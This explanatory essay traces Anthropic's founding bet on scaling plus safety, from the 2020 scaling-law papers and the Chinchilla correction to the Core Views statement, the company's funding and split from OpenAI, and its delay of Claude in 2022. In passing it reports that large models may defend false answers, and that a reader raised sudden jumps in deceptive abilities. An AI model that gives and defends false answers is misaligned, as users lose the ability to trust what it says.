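| Scaling laws for images, video and mathematics | October 2020 | Kaplan, Brown, Mann, Dario Amodei, McCandlish |

The scaling-law paper credits Amodei with guidance throughout the project, not with leading it. Olah co-wrote none of the four papers, but this one thanks him and Clark for discussions and comments on drafts, so he at least knew the results early. Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI when the others left, co-wrote the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

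### Beyond text, and a correction

The January paper had left open whether the curves were specific to language. In October the team published *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which covers images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts a sequence one piece at a time, as a language model does with words. In all four domains the loss fell smoothly as models and compute grew, this time following a power law plus a constant. The constant is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which remains because part of the data is impossible to predict.

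The most suggestive result came when the team took models that had learned to generate images and trained them a little further to name what an image shows. Larger models made fewer naming errors, even at sizes where the loss for generating images had begun to level off. So a flat loss curve need not mean that larger models have stopped gaining useful skills. This is some evidence for the abilities claim, though only for one skill, and it strengthened the case, which Amodei says he had made in 2017, that scale was a general principle.

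In March 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected the 2020 advice on how to scale model size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size to find the size with the lowest loss. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. For a hundredfold increase in compute, they recommended a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text, whereas the 2020 advice was a model about 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times the text.

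To test whether model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and it needed less compute to run because it was smaller. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the precision of some estimates, but did not dispute that model size and data should grow equally.

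The 2020 paper contained warnings. Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers in 2017 had found that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of their own result. They also wrote that they had not tried higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each step, for runs they stopped early, although they recommended stopping early. Their datasets varied in size by little more than a factor of a hundred up to the point where the fit broke down, while their models varied by a factor of millions.

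More compute still helped, but the old advice divided it wrongly between model size and training data. The mistake even favoured believers in scaling, since developers following that advice had been getting less from their money than scaling could give. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

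## What was Anthropic's founding premise in 2021?

Dario Amodei traces the founders' decision to leave OpenAI at the end of 2020 to two beliefs. In a July 2023 conference interview with Jeremy Kahn, published by Fortune (2023), he said that he and some colleagues had held both more strongly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that models keep improving as developers add compute, with "almost no end to this". The second was that adding compute doesn't determine what a model's values should be, so developers also need to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend. The colleagues who held both beliefs, and trusted one another, left to start a company, giving up access to GPT-3 and the Microsoft supercomputer that had trained it.

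The full premise is that developers will keep building larger models because scaling works. It is also that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need large models to study. On this view, one organisation should both build large models and do safety research, and it should not answer to people who care about only one of them.

By July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, any founder of an AI company had reason to include scaling in the company's story. Documents from 2021 and early 2022 are better evidence of what Anthropic's founders thought when they started.

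### The first announcement

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. It planned to spend the money on compute-intensive research to make large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. A steerable system does what people direct it to do, and an interpretable one lets researchers see how it reaches its answers. Amodei said the goal was to make AI "more capable, general, and reliable" and then deploy it, though he expected to concentrate on research at first.

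Most of this is about safety, with scale taken for granted. Three of the seven earlier projects Anthropic listed as its team's work concern scale: GPT-3, the scaling laws and the 2018 count of training compute. The other four are about interpreting models or making them safe. Anthropic did not write that larger models would keep improving, or that safety research depends on having them. The size of the funding round is a better clue to its view of scaling, since it could have paid for about 25 training runs the size of GPT-3's, by Branwen's estimate of what that run cost.

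The press took up the safety theme. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) describes the problem as models like GPT-3 absorbing harmful biases from the internet and being hard to inspect. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* stresses reliability and human feedback. Readers in 2021 saw Anthropic as a company that would make language models behave better, and its public image did not include a forecast about scaling.

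### The "focused bet"

The Amodeis gave a much fuller account in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast episode from 4 March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, also co-founded the institute, and the podcast's listeners care about the risks of AI. If the siblings adjusted their story for this audience, they would have stressed safety.

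Dario Amodei put scale first in his summary. He said the group had been at OpenAI "trying to make this focused bet on basically scaling plus safety", then rephrased it as safety with scaling as a big part of the path to AGI. They decided it would be better to make the bet in an organisation wholly devoted to it than inside a larger one. Daniela Amodei described capabilities research as a central pillar with safety research wrapped around it like a helix. Her brother compared large models to a cluster of computers. He saw them as infrastructure, blank and probably unaligned at first, and said that what a developer does on top of them decides whether the result is good or bad.

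This account gives the whole premise, and it was recorded before the public success of chatbots could have influenced it. It is still a recollection of 2020, though made only about fifteen months later.

Recent writers tend to describe only half of the founding premise. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) calls the company hyper-focused from the start on "one big bet", the supremacy of scaling laws. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Neither half alone matches what Amodei said in the 2022 interview. He told the host, Lucas Perry, that the case for AI as a threat to humanity is "an argument with many steps" that seemed at least potentially legitimate. He preferred to work on problems that existing models had, in ways that might carry over to later models.

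### Why safety research would need large models

The step from scaling to safety carries most of the weight in the premise, and the siblings offered two reasons for it.

Daniela Amodei said that models of different sizes fail in different ways. If someone repeatedly asks a small model a question it can't answer, it may start giving incoherent replies. A larger model may give a false answer and keep defending it. She added that nobody at Anthropic thought the model intended to deceive. Researchers with only small models would never see the second kind of failure.

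Dario Amodei's reason was that abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which he and his colleagues had published the month before, made that case with three-digit addition. In the interview he connected it to an old worry that AI might change very fast as it approaches human level. Researchers can't study that transition yet, but they can study smaller jumps in today's models. He warned against assuming that the later part of the curve will look like the earlier part.

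The paper also gave a reason to expect other developers to keep scaling, since predictable loss makes the investment less risky. Amodei told Perry that people therefore have a strong incentive to build models whose behaviour they don't understand, a combination he found "a little disquieting". If he was right, others would have built large models even if Anthropic had not. That matters to the premise because it gives a company worried about safety a reason to build such models.

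*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2021, applied the premise. The team wrote example conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and used them to prompt language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more the prompt improved its behaviour. Large models also kept their other abilities, while small ones lost some, so someone who had tested only small models would have wrongly concluded that improving a model's behaviour weakens its other abilities.

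Askell and colleagues also compared ways of training models on human values, including giving them good answers to copy and training them to rank better and worse answers. Ranking did much better than copying, and its advantage often grew with scale. Amodei played down the paper to Perry, calling it "a collection of all the dumbest stuff we can think of", meant as a baseline for later work. The paper's design is more revealing than its techniques because the team plotted the performance of safety methods against model size, as Kaplan and colleagues had done with loss.

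This part of the argument has limits, some of which Amodei stated himself. He told Perry that academics could do a good deal of safety work without large models. Anthropic's first interpretability paper, led by Chris Olah, studied networks of only one and two layers. These networks contained pairs of components, called induction heads, that find an earlier passage like the current one and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Amodei said the same pattern appeared in large models, so in this case small models were a good guide to large ones.

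"The largest models" also overstates what the founders were asking for. Askell's biggest model was less than a third the size of GPT-3. Amodei said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models way bigger than those of other organisations, and should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Even so, a company that promises to stay close to the state of the art has to spend more whenever its competitors do.

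### How far did they think scaling would go?

Perry raised a common criticism with the Amodeis. He said that scaling up existing models to reach AGI is like adding fuel to a rocket, which does nothing to aim it at the moon.

Dario Amodei partly agreed. He distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. Under what he called the "straw version", scaling up a language model from 10 billion or 100 billion parameters eventually produces AGI, perhaps at 100 trillion. "That is definitely not our view," he said. He did not rule it out, but thought it unlikely in practice.

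He gave several reasons. A model trained on the whole internet learns chess mostly from amateurs, so even imitating its data perfectly would not make it better than the best players. Text leaves out skills that involve the physical world. Next-word prediction also treats all words alike, though two or three sentences may decide whether a ten-page document is any good. A large enough model would get those sentences right too, but it might need more chips than anyone could build.

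He did accept that "scaling is the core ingredient, but it's not the only ingredient". Developers would add RL, human feedback, images and other data, and external tools, and would then have to scale each of these massively. He thought the rocket comparison supported his side, because a rocket first needs enough thrust to leave the Earth.

This is the best evidence on the human-level claim from the period between Anthropic's founding and ChatGPT's release. Amodei expected scaling to be necessary but did not expect it to be sufficient. That view fits his later description of the Big Blob document, which included RL among the objectives worth scaling. It also supports what he told Patel in August 2023 about his doubts after GPT-3.

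His tone had changed by that conversation with Patel. Seventeen months earlier, he had said that pure scaling would probably fall short because average loss might miss the few words that matter most. He raised the same problem with Patel but thought it unlikely to stop progress. His confidence may have risen after ChatGPT, or he may have come to take for granted the ingredients needed beyond scale. Using his 2023 interviews as evidence of his views in 2021 would make the founding belief sound firmer than it was.

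### Who paid for it

Amodei stated both parts of the premise in Anthropic's second funding announcement. He said the company would explore "the predictable scaling properties of machine learning systems" while closely examining how capabilities and safety issues emerge unpredictably at scale. The round raised $580 million for "large-scale experimental infrastructure". Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, dates the round to April 2022. Anthropic had around 40 people, so it raised about $14.5 million per person, far more than a company would need for salaries.

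Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, led the round. In the two announcements, Anthropic named individuals and a research centre concerned with emerging risks as backers, but no venture capital firms.

That fits what Anjney Midha, one of the company's first investors, remembers. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) reports that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* quotes him recalling that the firms he had introduced to the founders replied, "what's GPT-3?" Midha benefits from a story in which he saw what others missed, but the investor lists give it some support.

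Midha has also recalled being asked for $500 million. If he is right, the request would be strong evidence that the founders planned to build much larger models, because it was a hundred times what Branwen thought GPT-3 had cost to train. The announcements can't confirm the figure, since they show what Anthropic raised and not what it asked for. The first round raised a quarter of that amount, but the second brought the total to $704 million within a year of the first announcement, so a request for $500 million is at least plausible.

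| Date | Document | Half of the premise it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic, first funding round | Safety, with scale assumed |
| December 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Safety, measured at many scales |
| February 2022 | Ganguli and colleagues | Both: predictable loss, unpredictable abilities |
| March 2022 | Future of Life Institute interview | Both, and the need for a separate organisation |
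| April 2022 | Anthropic, second funding round | Both |

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) return to the emphasis of the first announcement. They state the company's public benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose does not mention scale. It comes from an amended certificate of incorporation, so the company may have worded it differently in 2021.

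Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding. Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that the founders chose this legal form because it protects the company if it puts its mission ahead of shareholders' returns. Her example was a language model that Anthropic held back for more safety research when investors wanted to sell it.

Scale is evident elsewhere in the filing. Mowshowitz estimates the commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, and reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. When Perry asked about recursive self-improvement in 2022, Amodei replied that it might someday be the end of the process but was "not something we can do right now". Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

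### Why they left OpenAI

The premise explains why the founders wanted such an organisation, but not why OpenAI couldn't be one. Accounts of the split differ on this, and most come from people with a stake in the answer.

The earliest explanation for the split from OpenAI is commercial direction. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, it said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". Waters and Kruppa (2021) gave a less friendly version in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*. Two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. These sources were anonymous, but they spoke within months of the events, sooner than anyone quoted since.

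Amodei rejects this explanation. He told Fridman in 2024 that the group had not left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He pointed out that he had helped to build GPT-3, the model OpenAI commercialised, and had been involved in selling it. But he acknowledged a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. The two accounts are closer than they look, since a dispute over direction can follow a deal without being about whether to make money.

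Amodei says he left OpenAI over safety. He told the CFR audience in 2025 that OpenAI talked about building AI in the right way, but that he and his colleagues were not convinced the company was serious about it. His earlier research and the projects his team chose at Anthropic show that he cared about safety, but not that OpenAI neglected it. When he said this, he was also the head of a competitor that marketed itself on safety.

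Amodei has also presented the split as a matter of trust. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he says that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and have sincere motives, and that anyone who works for leaders without sincere motives is contributing to something bad. Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive at the time of the split and still is. This account is harsher than the one Amodei gave in March 2022, when he spoke only of a bet that had outgrown its surroundings. He may have been holding back in 2022, or five years of rivalry may have made him remember the split more harshly.

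Ilya Sutskever's testimony suggests that the dispute was over control of OpenAI's research. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said that Amodei had wanted to run all of the research and have Greg Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. As OpenAI's chief scientist in 2020, Sutskever was well placed to know, but he was recalling events from five years earlier, and Amodei's terms would have taken away much of his own authority.

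These explanations overlap considerably. A research head who doubts that his superiors will handle a dangerous technology carefully has good reason to demand control, and to leave if he doesn't get it. Sutskever's account makes the conflict sound more personal than the founders' accounts do, but it doesn't contradict what they say about safety.

None of these accounts describes an argument over whether scaling works. Amodei told the CFR audience that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted it, and Sutskever had been pressing for more compute since 2017. The founders' belief in scaling made them think safety was urgent, but it also gave them a strong reason to stay at OpenAI, which had the chips. They still left to start a company that had none, and took more than a year to raise the money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure".

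## What did the Core Views statement of March 2023 claim about scaling?

Anthropic's fullest account of its bet on scaling is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement that it posted on its website on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic released Claude the same month. The company said the time seemed right to publish the statement because more people had become aware of AI progress.

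### The argument in eight steps

The part about scaling takes up only a page or so, and the most specific forecasts are in a footnote. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AI improves through three ingredients: training data, compute and better algorithms. Researchers can measure compute fairly well, but Anthropic conceded that algorithmic progress is "more difficult to measure".
2. Compute for the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Hernandez and Amodei had measured this at OpenAI, but only up to 2018.
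3. Scaling laws make improvement predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had measured this for loss. Anthropic wrote more broadly that developers can make AI systems "smarter in a predictable way", which goes beyond the measurement.
4. Compute will keep growing, by perhaps 1,000-fold over the next five years. This is an extrapolation from trends in cost and spending. Anthropic argued that there was plenty of room, because training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. It also allowed that progress "might slow or halt".
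5. That much extra compute could produce AI that matches people at most tasks, perhaps within a decade. This is a judgement, and Anthropic called it one.
6. Such AI would change society enormously. Most or all knowledge work might become automatable, and AI that helps with AI research could speed up the change. This is also a judgement, which Anthropic introduced with "If any of this is correct".
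7. Nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave well, so safety research is urgent. Anthropic had evidence of misbehaviour in existing models, but how hard the problem will become is a judgement. It described scenarios in which safety turns out to be easy, hard or impossible, and gave no odds.
8. Some of that research needs frontier models, the most capable of their day. This is a judgement too. Anthropic argued that the worst dangers might appear only near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by checking its answers against written principles.

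The forecast depends most on the inference that more compute would bring human-level ability. Anthropic estimates in a footnote that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much as GPT-3. A further 1,000-fold increase would be a bigger jump than either. Under the 2020 scaling law, it would cut loss by about 29 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. These reductions in loss do not show how much compute human-level ability would require.

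Anthropic based its forecast on its experience with the models. It wrote that a jump of this size "feels to many of us like it could result in" human-level performance, and described its method as informed intuition. It added that most of the disagreement inside the company was about how much more capable a given jump in compute would make a model. So the staff largely agreed about the measurements.

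### How confident was the company?

In the footnote, Anthropic argued that publicly available facts support "a greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade. In the main text, it acknowledged that "this whole picture may be completely wrongheaded", but said that people at Anthropic tend to think the picture is more likely right than wrong, though their work may have biased them.

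Anthropic thought outsiders should accept at least a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, while "more likely than not" describes what its own people believed about the picture as a whole, including rapid progress and its effects. The lower figure is nearly impossible to refute, because a 10 per cent estimate would still be reasonable if nobody had built human-level AI by March 2033.

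Danny Hernandez, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, defended the 10 per cent figure that August in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023). He defined human-level AI as systems that could do his job, and everyone else's at his company, at least as well as they could. His intuition came from the gap between GPT-3 and Claude, which represented about two years of progress. He expected a jump of similar size every two years for as long as the underlying trends held. He said most people would have thought the 10 per cent view weird three or five years earlier, and many would now give a higher figure.

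Because of that change in opinion, the statement alone can't show early belief. By March 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT, and expecting larger models to improve took much less foresight than it had in 2019. The statement is good evidence of what Anthropic believed that month, and it is specific enough for later readers to check.

### What it remembered about the 2010s

Anthropic also wrote that in the mid-2010s "some of us noticed that larger AI systems were consistently ...", and that they theorised the total compute budget might be the most important ingredient. Anthropic was recalling events from seven or eight years earlier.

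Older documents support much of it. Amodei's team at Baidu measured the benefit of larger networks and more data in 2015. The list of three ingredients is almost identical to the one at the start of OpenAI's post on compute, which Amodei co-wrote in May 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT. That post also contains the tenfold growth rate, the view that more compute seems to improve performance predictably, and the conclusion that people should start work on safety straight away.

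The 2018 post has no scaling law, no forecast of human-level ability and no ten-year horizon. It also doesn't argue that safety researchers must build frontier models. Anthropic's founders added the scaling law in 2020 and made the case for large models in 2021 and 2022. Of the statement's claims, the date and the probability have the least support from before ChatGPT.

Anthropic wrote that many of its people had thought very rapid progress "quite likely" since the discovery of scaling laws, but that in 2019 they could also imagine several "walls" that might stop it: handling images and sound as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transferring skills between tasks, and long-term memory. These doubts fit Amodei's later recollection that he gave scaling an even chance that year. A company promoting its foresight also had little reason to invent them.

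Anthropic was quick to list logical reasoning among the walls that had fallen, yet five months later Hernandez said that models were worse at reasoning than at remembering things. Both statements can be true if "fallen" means only that models had begun to make progress, but Anthropic did not define the word.

### How the history changed for the Senate

Anthropic repeated this account nine months later in Kaplan (2023), *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, written for a Senate meeting on 6 December about AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". The statement reuses whole sentences from the March text. The differences are small, but most of them change the account in the same direction.

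| Subject | Anthropic, March 2023 | Kaplan, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger systems in the mid-2010s | "some of us noticed" they were smarter | "we discovered" they were smarter |
| Possible walls in 2019 | Five listed | Left out |
| Chance of human-level AI | More than 10% within a decade | No figure |
| Chance that the whole picture is wrong | Stated openly | Left out |
| How AI's impact will turn out | "we aren't confident it will go well" | Benefits "will be truly profound" |

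Changing "noticed" to "discovered" suggests that nobody else had already seen the pattern. Changing "some of us", meaning a few future founders, to "we" in a statement on behalf of Anthropic suggests that the company made the discovery, though it did not exist until 2021.

Kaplan can't have been part of that "we". In his June 2025 talk to would-be founders, he said he had worked on AI for only about six years, so he started around 2019. He also recalled that "a lot of people were noticing" that larger models did better, and that his contribution was to ask how much better. This account is more modest than the one he gave the Senate, and it fits the published record better.

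The change may well be innocent. Kaplan had to fit the company's views, its research and its new safety policy into a few pages, and people often cut hedges first when they shorten a text. He also cut the sentence crediting the team with leading the work on GPT-3, which he would probably have kept if he had wanted to boast. He kept the warning that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, though without the words "often laughably so". But a senator who read only the December version would have thought the team believed in scaling earlier and more firmly than the March version supports.

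### Could the growth rate last?

Critics had questioned the tenfold figure long before Anthropic repeated it. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that between 2012 and 2018 higher spending had multiplied compute by about 40,000, and better chips by about eight. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an early analysis of how long this growth could last, notes that the price of computation falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, a developer who increased compute tenfold a year would go from a $5 million training run to one costing between $28 billion and $190 billion in five years.

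In 2021, Lyzhov argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using figures for 123 notable systems. The compute used to train most systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. From late 2015, large companies began training a few giant models, starting with AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. A single line drawn through both groups looks very steep around 2016 and flat afterwards. Compute for the giant models alone doubled about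 every ten months, though Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 of them and warned that the slower rate might be noise.

Although Anthropic put the tenfold annual growth in the past tense, neither it nor Kaplan mentioned that this rate had ended, so a reader could easily take it for the current one. But the footnote's forecast of a 1,000-fold increase in five years doesn't rely on that rate, which would give a 100,000-fold increase. The table converts each estimate into growth per year.

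| Estimate | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Amodei | 2012 to 2018 | About 10-fold |
| Lyzhov | 2018 to 2021 | Less than 1.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, giant models | 2015 to 2022 | About 2.3-fold |
| Anthropic, looking back | GPT-3 to early 2023 | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic, looking ahead | 2023 to 2028 | About 4-fold |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold |

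The objection therefore weakens Anthropic's account of the past more than its forecast. Epoch AI's figure is slightly above the rate Anthropic assumed, but it might not hold for the whole decade. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs will reach their longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027.

Garfinkel raised a different objection in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, accepting the growth rate but disputing what follows from it. OpenAI had presented its data as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, and Garfinkel replied that the same data can easily support the opposite conclusion. If the progress of the 2010s took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, then each advance cost more than it seemed to, and progress may slow when the money runs short. Anthropic's comparison with the Hubble telescope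 partly answers this, since it shows that the money had not yet run short in 2023.

### Whose interests does the argument serve?

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found the statement "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk. His main complaint, in online working notes last updated in April 2023, was that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the company all stood to gain from building more powerful AI faster, so a promise to act otherwise needed a long justification. He also asked whether other developers would take any notice of Anthropic's safety research.

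Matuschak quoted a sharper version from Oliver, of the organisation Lightcone, who thought the plan amounted to trusting Anthropic's leaders to be more careful than their rivals. Oliver said he could judge those leaders' character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, whose founder had led Anthropic's second funding round.

Anthropic's text contains partial answers. It mentions that competitive races could lead companies to release untrustworthy systems, and that safety research on large models might speed up dangerous technology. In it, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if they met safety standards. Six months later the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaplan told the Senate that this policy would implicitly require a pause in training if safety work fell behind. On an online forum where Anthropic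 staff answered questions about the statement, Clark wrote that his policy team tried to give officials impartial advice, including points that did not favour the company.

The only bias Anthropic admitted to was the kind that comes from working on AI. It did not mention that its forecast also helps it raise funds. The omission doesn't make the forecast wrong, and the founders had published parts of the argument before they had a company to finance. But they had a commercial reason to present those parts with more confidence in 2023 than in 2018.

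### From predictable loss to unpredictable effects

In the statement's summary, Anthropic called continuing AI progress "a predictable consequence" of growing compute. But it also wrote that large models differ from small ones in "sudden, unpredictable" ways, and that predicting the behaviour of AI systems is very difficult even for the near future. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had made the same distinction a year earlier, arguing that the unpredictable side of these models makes it hard to foresee what happens once people use them.

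Hernandez tried to reconcile the two. He told Clearer Thinking that forecasting any specific ability is quite a bit harder than forecasting whether models will become more impressive overall. But usefulness can also increase suddenly. He said speech recognition improved steadily for years but frustrated its users until it reached roughly 95 per cent accuracy and products such as Amazon's Alexa became popular. A loss curve doesn't show where such a threshold lies, so it can't be used to predict when the effects on jobs or society that Anthropic forecast would occur.

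This matters more for the claim that a safety-minded company should build frontier models than for the case for safety research. To justify the research, Anthropic needed only to show that transformative AI was plausible enough to prepare for, and a 10 per cent chance would be enough. Building frontier models has risks of its own. One critic on the forum argued that a company that expected to be surprised by its next model should stop scaling until it understood how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

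Another reader asked how seriously Anthropic took the possibility of a sudden jump in dangerous abilities such as deception. An employee replied that the company expected some continuity, and that even the abrupt changes seen so far tended to happen over a tenfold increase in compute, which gives researchers some chance to see them coming. The employee added that the company would not rule out more sudden changes. In 2026, another commenter called the critic's proposal a "sad missed opportunity". The commenter wrote that researchers in 2023 could have studied a gain as clear as learning to multiply three-digit numbers, while the next gains will probably be too vague to pin down.

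## Why did Anthropic not release Claude in 2022?

Anthropic had a working version of Claude for most of a year before the public could use it. The company disclosed this in its Core Views statement, and Dario Amodei has since told the story several times as an example of putting safety ahead of profit. The story also bears on scaling, because if Anthropic held the model back out of worry about releasing it, the decision is evidence that the founders thought it was powerful.

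### How the explanation has changed

Anthropic first explained the decision in two sentences of the March 2023 statement, in a passage on capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general. It wrote that it mostly doesn't publish this research because it doesn't want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It said it had finished training a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It said it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

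The first account implies a concern about racing, though Anthropic did not say so. Other companies' progress would affect the timing if Anthropic was worried about being ahead, but not if it only wanted to keep Claude for its researchers. The remark about the gap also implies that in 2022 Anthropic thought Claude was well ahead of anything the public could use.

In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it "didn't cause the big acceleration" that followed ChatGPT. Time magazine's 2024 profile of the company, which featured the decision not to release Claude prominently, dates it to the summer of 2022 and attributes it to fear of the consequences. Amodei told Time, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." Singh, who retold the story when Anthropic went public in November 2026, describes employees arguing on Slack about whether to release the model.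 Some thought that releasing Claude would lead other developers to rush out their own chatbots with less testing.

He also compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in a passage from the profile that a blog reposted as *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024). In this game, two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent. Each is tempted to betray, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. Amodei argued that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for being responsible, and he said he wanted to change that. The comparison explains why holding back puts a company at a disadvantage, but not why a company would do it alone, since a prisoner who stays silent while the other betrays him gets the worst result.

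In March 2025 Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic had delayed Claude by "roughly six months". He said the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties, and that it was also unsure it wanted to be the one to start a race. He thought the delay had had real commercial consequences but had set the company's culture.

Amodei gave his most dramatic account in a conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, published in February 2026 and transcribed as The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). NDTV reported him saying that he and his colleagues had feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. They waited until someone else released a chatbot, concluded that the race had started, and then released theirs. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive"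 and said it had probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI and gained the world a few months.

| Told in | Where | When, according to the account | Reason for waiting | Cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Core Views | Trained in spring 2022 | Safety research; care about showing frontier capabilities | None |
| August 2023 | Podcast with Patel | Before late 2022 | Not causing an acceleration | None |
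| 2024 | Time | Summer 2022 | Fear of the consequences | The market punishes restraint |
| March 2025 | CFR | Just before ChatGPT, for about six months | Doubts about Claude's safety; fear of starting a race | "Real commercial consequences" |
| February 2026 | Podcast with Kamath | 2022, before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race | "Very commercially expensive" |

The seasons are compatible, because Anthropic could have trained the model in spring and debated its release in summer. "Roughly six months" is harder to reconcile with the dates. March 2023 was ten to twelve months after spring 2022, so Amodei must have been counting from a later point, perhaps from about September, when Anthropic could have launched the model.

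The accounts also describe the withheld model slightly differently. In 2023 Anthropic called it the first version of Claude, and in 2026 Amodei called it an early version of Claude 1, which suggests it was a draft of the model released in March 2023. Either way, Anthropic had months to keep improving it, so the released model was probably not quite the same one the staff had argued about.

Safety appears in almost every version, but its role changes. Core Views described Claude as a tool for safety research. At the CFR event, Amodei doubted whether Claude was safe. By the time he spoke to Kamath, he saw the danger mainly in what competitors would do in response. A company can have all of these reasons at once, and each interviewer heard a short version. Still, over the years the accounts have increasingly emphasized the motive that reflects best on Anthropic, more than any other, and have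 also described a larger cost. The larger cost partly reflects hindsight, since nobody in March 2023 could say how much the lead in consumer AI would be worth.

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was public and well documented. Anthropic said in a statement less than a year later that it had held Claude back, but its thinking at the time of the decision is much less well documented because the Slack messages are not public.

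### What Anthropic could build in 2022

Two research papers describe Anthropic's assistants that year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came out in April, the same season in which the company says it trained Claude. *Constitutional AI* (2022) followed in December, just after ChatGPT. Neither paper uses the name Claude for its models, so their connection to Claude is an inference from the dates.

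Both teams began with a pretrained language model and turned it into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback. A paid worker types a request, the model produces two answers, and the worker marks the better one. The team uses many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer a person would choose. The assistant then learns by trial and error to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

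The workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. They asked for ordinary assistance in the helpfulness task and tried to provoke bad answers in the harmlessness task, a practice called red teaming. For example, a worker might ask how to read a partner's private messages, then mark the refusal as the more harmless answer.

Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle about once a week, using fresh choices from the workers to update the preference model and the assistant. This required people to hold conversations with the latest model, which strongly suggests that by April 2022 Anthropic already had something like a chatbot in regular use, with paid workers as the users. The training also improved the model's scores on almost all the language tests the team tried, and it combined well with specialised skills such as writing Python code and summarising text.

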